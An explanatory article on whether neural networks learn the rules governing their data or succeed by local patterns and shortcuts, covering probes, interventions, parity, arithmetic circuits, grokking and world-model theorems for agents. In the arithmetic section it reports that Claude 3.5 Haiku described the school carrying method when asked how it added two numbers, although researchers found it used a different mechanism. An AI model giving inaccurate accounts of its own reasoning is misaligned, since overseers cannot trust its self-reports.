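# Whether trained agents learn the rules that govern their world or succeed by patterns alone

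## What it means to learn the rule behind the data

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples or trial and error rather than from written instructions. Many perform well in settings that follow compact rules, such as board games, planetary orbits and simulated physics. A governing regularity is a compact rule that generates the data and still holds outside the training cases. Examples include the law of gravitation and the disc-flipping rule of the board game Othello. Researchers disagree about whether a network that performs well has learned the governing regularity or patterns that give the same answers on the training cases. Testing the network on other cases can reveal the difference, because the patterns may fail there.

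### Training and what it leaves open

A network computes an answer by passing numbers that encode the input through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and produces a new list, and these lists make up the network's internal activity. The answer depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training changes in small steps to improve the network's answers.

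A network trained by prediction receives part of a record and has to produce the next piece. Language models are first trained this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that the model assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment, and training penalises its errors. The record can also be a list of Othello moves or the successive positions of a planet.

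In training by reward, the network controls an agent, and a numerical score (the reward) rises when the agent makes progress on its task. Zhu (2026) sets out the standard formalism in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At each moment the world is in some state *s*, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next. The agent takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability p(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The function p is the transition rule. The agent often observes only part of the state, so its policy, the function that picks actions, has to work from the history of observations and actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. An agent is model-free if its designers neither give it a simulator of the environment nor explicitly train it to build one.

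Both kinds of training score only the network's outputs, not how it arrives at them, so two networks that give the same outputs score the same even if they work very differently inside. The extreme case is a lookup table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine, now known as Blockhead, that imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous memorised table. Beckmann and Queloz use Blockhead to illustrate the deflationary view that language models only match statistical patterns.

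### Senses of "world model"

Much of the dispute uses the term "world model", which Zhu calls "surprisingly ambiguous". It can refer to a learned simulator, a video generator, or a system that predicts observations and actions together. In model-based reinforcement learning, where designers supply a model or train a dedicated part of the system to be one, the term covers both the state of the environment and how actions change it.

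Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a narrower definition, under which a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps its internal activity onto a simplified description of the world. This definition covers only the state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. They also do not infer a world model from good behaviour. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that this program has a model of the game.

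A network could represent a board accurately and still have no general procedure for working out how a move changes it. So the claim that a network "has a world model" is incomplete if it leaves out whether the network models the state, the transition rule, or both.

### Four claims, and the example of parity

"The network has learned the rule" can mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

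- The behaviour claim: the network's outputs fit the rule on familiar cases.
- The readability claim: an observer can read the state from the network's internal activity.
- The use claim: the network's outputs depend on that state.
- The compactness claim: one compact computation covers all cases, and it carries over to new tasks that the same rule governs.

Parity is about the smallest problem on which learning the rule differs from succeeding by patterns alone. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The rule is to start at "even" and flip on every 1. For the string 1101, the running answer goes odd, even, even, odd. The state is a single bit, the parity so far, and the transition rule adds the next bit to it and keeps the remainder after division by two.

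No test on ten-bit strings can distinguish the flip rule from a table that lists all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them with the right answer beside each. But the table has no entries for eleven-bit strings, and its existing entries don't determine what the new ones should be. There are 2,048 eleven-bit strings, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ ways to fill in their answers, all consistent with the original table. A table for 100-bit strings would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries, while the flip rule would still need two states and four transitions.

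The table satisfies the behaviour claim and fails the readability claim. It matches a whole string to an answer, and the parity after five bits appears nowhere in the process. (The final parity does appear, but only because it is the output. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by reserving the word "emergent" for models that no simple function can recover from the output.)

In parity, knowing nine bits of a random ten-bit string doesn't help predict the answer, because the last bit can flip it. No cue taken from part of the string beats guessing. In most worlds, partial cues do help. A chess player who just counts the pieces, for example, will often be right about who is winning. In such worlds a network can also do well with local rules, which are simple condition-and-response patterns that work in a limited range of cases, or with shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer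 in training but don't make it right.

Behaviour on finitely many cases can sometimes settle whether a system has learned the rule, if there is a limit on how complicated the system is. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves a result of this kind for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. If two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. The strings must be long enough to expose every internal state the two systems can reach. Ten bits are not enough for the table, because they don't show what it does with an eleventh.

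### What a probe can show

Researchers test the readability claim with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. For parity, an experimenter would run the network on many strings, record its activity after the fifth bit, and train a probe to predict from that activity alone whether the first five bits contain an odd number of 1s. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the activity with a threshold. The experimenter then tests the probe on strings that weren't used to train it.

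A probe's score means little by itself. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. A probe may score well because the fact was already easy to read from the input, before the network did anything. For example, the number of 1s in a string is the sum of its bits, so a linear probe can recover it from the raw string. Li and colleagues therefore call a model of the state "learned" only if no comparably simple function can read the same thing from the input. Parity, whether the number of 1s is odd or even, passes this test because no single threshold on a weighted sum of the bits separates odd strings from even ones.

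A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. Random weights turn the input into many new numbers, which the probe can recombine. If an untrained layer is wide enough, a linear probe on it can fit the parity of all 1,024 ten-bit strings. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted significant information from randomised networks. In a proper test, researchers also run the same probe on the same architecture with random weights, and attribute only the margin over that baseline to training.

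Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a check on the probe. They gave each word a random label and trained the probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Linear probes kept relatively high selectivity. Probes with extra layers often did not, so their high scores may reflect their capacity to memorise. A probe on the wide untrained layer just described could fit random labels to the 1,024 strings as perfectly as it fits parity, so the difference between the two fits would be zero.

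Even with good controls, a high probe score leaves open whether the network uses the information the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge how one sentence bears on another, using data in which a chosen property, such as past tense, never varied. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activity. A low score is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

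### Editing the activity

An intervention is an edit to a network's internal activity to test whether its behaviour depends on what was edited. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the main varieties. If a probe reads a property along a direction *w* in the activity *h*, the experimenter can erase that direction by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / |*w*|²) *w* and letting the computation continue. Another method, activation patching, copies part of the activity from a run on one input into a run on another. In the parity case, the experimenter would copy the activity after five bits of an odd string into a run on an even one. If the network relies on the running parity, its final answer should flip.

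Li and colleagues recount a well-known positive result from a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was favourable, so the reviewer's attitude could be read from the network. The network also used this information, since it wrote negative text when the researchers held the unit at one value and positive text when they held it at another.

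The information a probe can read from a network often differs from the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image network that counted simple shapes with perfect accuracy. In its final layers, probes could read the total count from the image patches that contained objects more than 90% of the time, but swapping those patches between images did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the same patches, yet moving one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. With three or four objects, the swaps moved the answer towards the source image's count but did not reliably reach it, so the patches probably carried a partial signal that the probe mostly missed.

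Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a similar gap in a network that solves Sudoku and mazes by revising its internal activity over many steps. By the last step, linear probes could read facts such as broken Sudoku constraints with about 90% accuracy. Erasing the directions those probes had found did no more damage than erasing random directions. However, erasing all of the slower-changing part of the activity lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3%, so the network depended on something there that the probes had not isolated. Without the random directions for comparison, the experimenters could not have told whether any damage from the targeted erasures was specific to the directions the probes had found.

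Interventions can also fail. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that an edit needs to remove all of the target property and leave unrelated information alone, and that real edits may do neither. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour after an edit does not prove that the network doesn't use the information, because it may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another path.

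### A state in use without a compact rule

Suppose a network judges whether a string has an odd number of 1s. It counts them correctly up to ten, then matches the count against a stored list of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A probe can read the count, and editing the count changes the answer, so the network does use the count. It still fails on a string with eleven 1s, because eleven is not on the list.

Transformers seem to face a version of this difficulty. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a formal language that matches what fixed-precision transformers can compute. For strings with at most 2*k* ones, they define parity in this language as a list of *k* + 1 cases (the count is 0, or 2, or 4, and so on). Checking whether a string has more than *k* ones needs an expression whose length grows only with the logarithm of *k*, and they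 prove that no expression that short exists for the parity task. Their upper bound on the number of training examples required is therefore exponential in *k* for parity and polynomial for the counting task. In experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly to longer strings on the counting task but failed to do so on parity, even at moderate values of *k* such as 50.

Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update their activity after each, can do better. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained one on every string up to length ten and tracked its internal states. At first these grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, like a lookup table. Then, as the training error reached zero, states began to merge. The researchers examined 103,460 pairs of strings whose states merged, and in every pair both strings required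 the same answers whatever symbols followed. The final machine had superfluous states but was equivalent to the two-state flip rule, and it worked on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

Merging did not always happen. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network they trained fitted its training set, but on strings of length 100 some scored at chance and others scored 100%, with a sharp boundary between the two outcomes. Their explanation is that merging two nearby internal states that require the same future answers can be the quickest way to reduce the error, provided the data are plentiful and the initial weights small. This is an example of inductive bias, a learning system's tendency towards one kind of solution when the data permit several.

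Longer strings test only half of the compactness claim. The other half is about new tasks, such as reporting how many times the running count was odd. Unlike a table of whole strings, a network that tracks the running parity already has what this task needs. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) draws the same contrast between Kepler's laws, which predict planetary orbits, and Newton's, which also cover cannonballs and tides.

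Researchers hold three broad views about what trained networks usually learn. On the local-rules view, networks succeed by using many narrow patterns, with no single underlying rule. On the world-model view, an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of tasks must contain a model of its world's transition rule, even if nobody designed it to have one. On the training-conditions view, what a network learns depends on the combination of its data, architecture and training objective, and it may learn the governing rule, a narrower formula or a shortcut.

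## The view that networks succeed with many local rules

On the local-rules view, a trained network is a large collection of narrow patterns. Each pattern adds a little support to some answers in the cases it fits. For 226 − 68, one pattern might support every answer between 150 and 180, and another might support every even answer. The network gives the correct answer, 158, because that answer has the most total support, and no part of the network has to carry out subtraction.

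One argument for this view is that training strengthens a pattern even if it lowers the error on only 5% of the training cases. A network that has learned half of a large collection of patterns will already get many answers right, whereas one that has learned half of a procedure such as carrying digits may get almost none. Large networks also have room for thousands of patterns, and a score based only on the outputs doesn't penalise a network for using many rules where one would do.

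If this view is right, a network's errors should be uneven, because the patterns it has learned can help much more with one problem than with another that is equally hard under the governing rule. The network should use mostly separate mechanisms for different kinds of case, so learning one kind should help little with another. Performance should drop suddenly outside the training conditions, where the patterns are missing or misleading.

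### Two cues that always agree

A linear model with two cues as inputs shows how training can settle on a cue whether or not it matters. Let *s* be a number that varies from one training example to the next. The first cue is *s*, the second is 3*s*, and the target is *s*. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the model predicts *w*₁*s* + 3*w*₂*s*, which is exactly right whenever *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only the first cue, (0, 1/3) use only the second, and infinitely many other solutions use both.

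Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. The second input is always three times the first, so *w*₂ changes three times as much as *w*₁. If both start at zero, *w*₂ = 3*w*₁ throughout training. Substituting gives *w*₁ + 9*w*₁ = 1, so training ends at *w*₁ = 0.1 and *w*₂ = 0.3. The first cue then supplies 0.1*s* of the prediction and the second supplies 0.9*s*, or 90%.

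This calculation does not depend on which cue is the real cause, and the training error is zero in either case. If the second cue is the cause, the model is nearly right and still predicts 0.9*s* when the first cue drops to zero. If the first cue is the cause, the model predicts only 0.1*s* when the second cue drops to zero, and −0.8*s* when the second cue changes sign.

The result depends on the two cues always agreeing in the training data. Suppose the data also include cases where the first cue is *s*, the second is 0 and the target is still *s*. Then only the weights (1, 0) fit every case, and gradient descent reaches them. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested data of this kind, varying each cue's reliability separately from its size in the input. Linear models relied on each cue about as much as the statistically best classifier would.

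Networks with even one layer of nonlinear units, which almost all practical networks have, relied too heavily on the larger cue. This happened even when the larger cue was less reliable (right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the smaller one), provided it was sufficiently larger (64 times as large in one experiment). Deeper networks were more biased. So data that separate the cues do not always prevent this bias in nonlinear networks.

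### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but not on data of a different kind. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same layout correctly, but could only guess when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned where the shapes appeared.

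They also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. Agents trained by reward can take shortcuts too, such as following the opponent's paddle in the video game Pong instead of the ball.

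Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that a network may rely on a shortcut and ignore better cues altogether, even when it could use both. They stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck, and trained four standard image networks to tell the two kinds of picture apart. All four reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their answers. The photographs were useful too, since one of the networks scored 95.4% when trained on them alone.

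Simplicity bias is the tendency to prefer simple functions over complex ones. Shah and colleagues built data with one simple cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy and several complex cues that were perfectly reliable. Networks trained on all the cues used only the simple one and scored about 95% on new data of the same kind. Networks trained without the simple cue scored 100%.

Learning one cue can keep a network from learning others, even when that cue is a real cause. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) discusses networks trained on infrared images, where the spectrum at each point partly reveals the right class. The spectra alone gave a mean accuracy of 82.6% in training and 76.0% on test images. The paper's hypothesis is that this easy partial success removes the pressure to learn spatial structure, which would generalise better.

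But simplicity bias does not always favour local rules, since a governing regularity is compact and may be the simplest way to account for a large body of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a calculation. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training answers in as few bits as possible. A candidate solution costs *L* bits to describe, plus an average of *D* extra bits per example for its imperfect predictions, so with *N* examples the total is *L* + *ND*. A complex rule replaces a simple shortcut once

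*N* > (*L*_rule − *L*_shortcut) / (*D*_shortcut − *D*_rule).

If the rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example, the switch comes at 20,000 examples.

They tested this with images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour offered a simple but unreliable shortcut. Networks trained on small datasets used colour, and those trained on larger ones used shape. In another version, each image also carried one of many small watermarks that predicted the answer better than shape did. With enough data, the networks abandoned shape for the watermarks, memorising a separate association for each one. More data therefore moved these networks towards whichever feature better predicted the training answers, which meant a general rule in the first version and a collection of local rules in the second. Across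 all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test because the governing rule is known and the training text contains many examples of it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, which reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol rather than digit by digit. They used activation patching to find the components that affect the model's answers to short problems such as "226 − 68 =". When they held everything else at its average value, those components accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

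Individual units, or neurons, in the second half of the network contributed most to the answer. About 200 per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce it. Many responded to a recognisable numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind.

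They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. Each problem fits several patterns, so the remaining ones often still produced the right answer. Removing neurons from several of a problem's patterns lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from patterns that didn't apply to it.

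This is strong evidence that the model uses the patterns, and some of the view's predictions hold. Errors were uneven, though not because the failed problems fit too few patterns. In fact they fit more on average, but the patterns gave slightly less total support to the right answer. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so sharing was limited but far from absent. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, the same kind of pattern already explained most of the arithmetic at the earliest stage of training when the model was any good at it. The researchers found no sign of an earlier, different method. (Others have reported a similar collection of rules in Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves.)

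The evidence that nothing more compact lies behind the patterns is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues chose the pattern types by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human-defined categories may not match the model's own. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes models that represent numbers as combinations of waves. Slow waves give the approximate size of the answer, and fast waves give properties such as whether it is even. A neuron that responds to even numbers fits both descriptions. Nikankin and colleagues reply that the waves are only part of the mechanism, since many other kinds of pattern also contribute.

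In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel pathways. One combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other works like a memorised table of single-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the approximate sum with the last digit gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which is not the method they had found.

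The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no plus sign. One example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is a local rule, but the model applies it across very different kinds of text, which counts against the prediction that cases share little.

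In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) set out to make a network use the same components for addition and subtraction. They took a small network that adds six-digit numbers, copied its weights into a larger network, and trained the larger network mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied components for both operations.

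### Replacing many steps with a few layers

The architecture may create some pressure towards local rules. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer processes the whole string at once through a fixed number of layers, so one with six layers cannot update a running parity a hundred times in a row. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied what it does instead.

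Liu and colleagues studied finite automata, which are machines with a limited set of states and a fixed transition rule, *q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ), where *q*ₜ is the state after the input symbol σₜ. Examples include parity and moving left and right along a short corridor. They call a method a shortcut if it gets the same results with far fewer layers than there are steps. A parallel shortcut can be right on every string of a given length, so the term does not mean a misleading cue here.

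One such method treats each symbol as an instruction. For parity, 1 means "flip" and 0 means "keep". The network combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, so that two flips become a keep, then combines the results in pairs until one instruction remains. A hundred symbols take seven rounds, since 2⁷ = 128. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate any finite automaton this way, with the number of layers growing only with the logarithm of the input's length. Many automata have even shallower solutions. For parity, a single layer can count all the 1s and then convert the count to odd or even.

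Transformers also found solutions in practice. The researchers trained networks of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings. Memorising whole strings can't explain this, because training on parity, for example, included at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings.

The parity networks failed when the proportion of 1s changed. In training, each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so only about three strings in 100,000 had fewer than 30 or more than 70 ones. Accuracy fell on counts that were rare in training, and it fell sharply on longer strings. A network that counted the 1s and checked the count against a stored list would be expected to fail in these ways. Some of the trained networks contained components that summed evenly over the string, which fits this explanation,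 though the researchers did not trace the full computation.

Recurrent networks kept perfect accuracy in both tests, as did transformers trained to write out each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent symbols.

Only one of the two parallel methods, counting, supports the local-rules view, because it replaces the transition rule with a stored list. The other method, combining instructions in pairs, still applies the rule, though in a different order, and it fails only when the string is too long for the number of layers.

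### A network that learned a compact algorithm

The clearest counterexample comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It eventually got nearly all the others right, and the researchers worked out how:

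1. The network converts each number *a* into a position on a circle, given by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It does this for five circles, each with its own frequency *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number.
2. It finds the position of the sum using standard identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
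4. It adds up these scores over the five circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

With a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998, a very narrow margin. With the network's five frequencies, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

Interventions confirmed that the network depends on this method. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

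For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. It then gradually built the trigonometric method, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. After about 9,400 passes, that accuracy rose suddenly as the memorised answers faded. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. It occurred only when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or some similar pressure. The penalty favours the trigonometric method because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

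*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same kind of trigonometric computation in an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned one of two algorithms for the task, "Clock" or "Pizza", so the compact solution a network finds may not be the only one.

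These results refute the claim that networks can only learn local rules. They are weaker evidence of what large networks usually do, because modular addition is a small, closed task. All 113 numbers appear in training, and only the pairings are new in testing, so there is no larger number on which the method could fail. The network also trained on this one problem for thousands of passes, whereas arithmetic is a small part of a language model's training text. Beckmann and Queloz argue that compact circuits and heuristics coexist within a single model, and that researchers should ask which kind handles a given task.

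### When local rules add up to the governing rule

A table with one local rule per input can match any computation on a finite set of inputs, as it did for ten-bit parity. Finding local rules inside a network therefore doesn't show that it lacks the governing rule. The important evidence is how many local rules the network needs as problems get larger, and whether its way of combining them still works on new cases.

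Claude's method for adding two-digit numbers gives the exact answer if its rough estimate is always within 5 of the true sum, because the last digit then determines which number is correct. An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95, because 85 and 105 are further away. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 89 would give 85, which is wrong by ten. Llama3-8B makes similar errors when it adds several numbers. Its wrong answers tend to match most digits of the right one but can be far from it in value.

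The same two pathways would not be enough for longer numbers. The estimate has to be accurate to within 5, which is about 2.5% of the range for two-digit sums (up to 198) but only 0.00025% for six-digit sums (up to almost two million). The model would need a far more precise estimate, or more pathways for the digits in between.

The school method of addition also consists of local rules. For each column, it takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 and gives a digit to write down and a new carry. A table of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries covers every case. The table works for numbers of any length because the same entries apply to every column and the carry holds everything the next column needs from the earlier ones, as long as the system can repeat the step often enough. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't repeat it enough times for every length in a single pass, unless it writes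 out its intermediate results.

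## The view that broadly capable agents must model their world

Local rules may be enough for an agent with only one task, but an agent that can follow many different instructions in the same environment seems to need something more general, because it can't have a separate rule for every instruction. On the world-model view, it needs an accurate version of the environment's transition rule.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He held that the world is its own best model, because an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can check the world whenever it needs a fact and so gains little from an internal copy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) grant in *General agents contain world models* that the success of model-free agents has largely supported Brooks, but they prove that any agent with broad enough abilities must have learned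 a model. The two positions may be compatible. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that Brooks was criticising representations that engineers build in by hand, and a network could still learn one that nobody intended.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, where taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a probability *P* that never changes. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and can get from any state to any other. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far as inputs, and never chooses at random.

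A simple goal is to reach a given state, or to take a given action there, now, on the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a chain that the agent must complete in order. A composite goal consists of one or more chains joined by "or", and its depth *n* is the number of simple goals in the longest chain. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot must base its choice on how likely each course is to succeed.

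The failure rate *δ* measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the same *δ* holds for every composite goal up to depth *n*. It makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or training.

Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error that shrinks as *n* grows. "World model" here means the transition rule.

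### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an experimenter wants to find out what the policy implies about *P*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s′*. The experimenter gives the agent a composite goal with two options:

- Take action *a* first. Then go to *s* and take action *a*, ten times over, landing in *s′* at most *k* times.
- Take a different action, *b*, first. Then make the same ten attempts, landing in *s′* more than *k* times.

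The first action only commits the agent to one of the options. The agent must then keep returning to *s* and trying again, with no deadline and no influence over where each attempt lands. Its best chance of success therefore depends only on *P* and on which option it picked. The number of attempts that land in *s′* follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin.

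If *P* = 0.3, there is a 38% chance of at most two landings in ten attempts and a 65% chance of at most three. The best policy therefore picks "more than *k*" when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most *k*" from 3 upwards. The experimenter raises *k* one step at a time and notes where the choice switches. A switch at 3 suggests that *P* is around 0.3. With 100 attempts the switch comes at 30, which gives a finer estimate.

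An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but *δ* limits how early or late the switch can be. With *δ* = 0.4, the agent could pick "at most *k*" at *k* = 2, because that option's 38% chance of success is more than 60% of the best available chance, which is 62%. It could not pick it at *k* = 1, where the option succeeds only 15% of the time. Repeating the procedure for every combination of *s*, *a* and *s′* gives the whole transition rule.

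### How accurate the estimate must be

Each attempt adds two links to the chain, and the first action adds one more, so *m* attempts make a goal of depth *n* = 2*m* + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The formula comes from the spread of the binomial distribution. The number of landings has mean *mP* and variance *mP*(1 − *P*). A switch far from the mean would require the agent to pick an option with a very small chance of success, which *δ* rules out. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how much probability can lie far from the mean, then gives the maximum distance between the switch and the mean. Dividing that distance by *m* gives the maximum error in *P*.

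For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with *δ* = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but at depth 501 its policy still determines *P* to within 0.1.

The limit on the error is less informative for rare transitions. For *P* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 51, it is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent may make the same choices as if the transition were impossible. Even a perfect agent would do so on these goals. Depth 51 allows 25 attempts, and a 1% event has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so "at most 0" is the better option. The same holds for any *P* below about 2.7%. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem at this depth without having learned that a rare accident is possible.

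### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Richens and colleagues' second theorem covers agents whose goals must all be met on the next step. Such an agent can be optimal if it has learned which action is most likely to work, even if it hasn't learned the probabilities. If one action opens a door 90% of the time and another 80%, the first is the right choice, and it would still be if the figures were 9% and 8%.

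The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of *P* from 0 to 1, and no procedure could use them to estimate *P* even roughly.

The longer goals of the first theorem avoid this problem because they compare a transition with a threshold that the experimenter can move. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gets the same effect without long chains by having the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds. Varying the odds reveals the event's probability. If the agent instead bets only on whether the event will happen, its choices may not reveal the probability. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities differ but the best bet is always the same. Fine comparisons therefore force an agent's choices to reflect exact probabilities,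 and planning far ahead is only one way to create such comparisons.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random movement 500 to 10,000 steps long. They then gave each agent a simpler kind of either-or goal, estimated the outcome probabilities from its choices alone, and compared these estimates with the true probabilities.

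With a maximum goal length of 10, the mean error was 0.171 for agents trained on the shortest records and 0.066 for those trained on the longest. With a maximum of 600, these errors fell to 0.155 and 0.031. The procedure seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 pairs of state and action about 100 times. By a rough calculation, its own estimate of a probability near 0.2 would then typically be off by about 0.03, close to the 0.031 that remained.

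Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes *δ* equal to 1. The theorem guarantees nothing at that value, but the procedure still worked because the average failure rate was low. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that assumes only a low average failure rate over the test goals.

However, these agents are designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiments therefore test whether an outsider can recover a model from behaviour, and are not evidence that model-free agents acquire one.

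### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to agents that don't see the whole state. For random choices, the proof requires *δ* below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin for its first action and then does its best wins half the time at every threshold. That is always at least half the best possible rate, and it reveals nothing about *P*. The error limit is looser too, at about 0.19 instead of 0.105 with *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and 25 attempts.

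The result for hidden states holds even if all states look identical to the agent, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". It holds because the test goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach *s* and take action *a* as often as the goal requires, so moving at random is optimal. Only the first choice matters, and making it well takes some arithmetic about *P* but no skill at navigating.

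Cifuentes notes two changes that might make the theorem false. The first is to define goals by what the agent observes instead of the true state. An agent that observes the same thing in every state could then be optimal whatever the value of *P*. The second is to penalize slowness.

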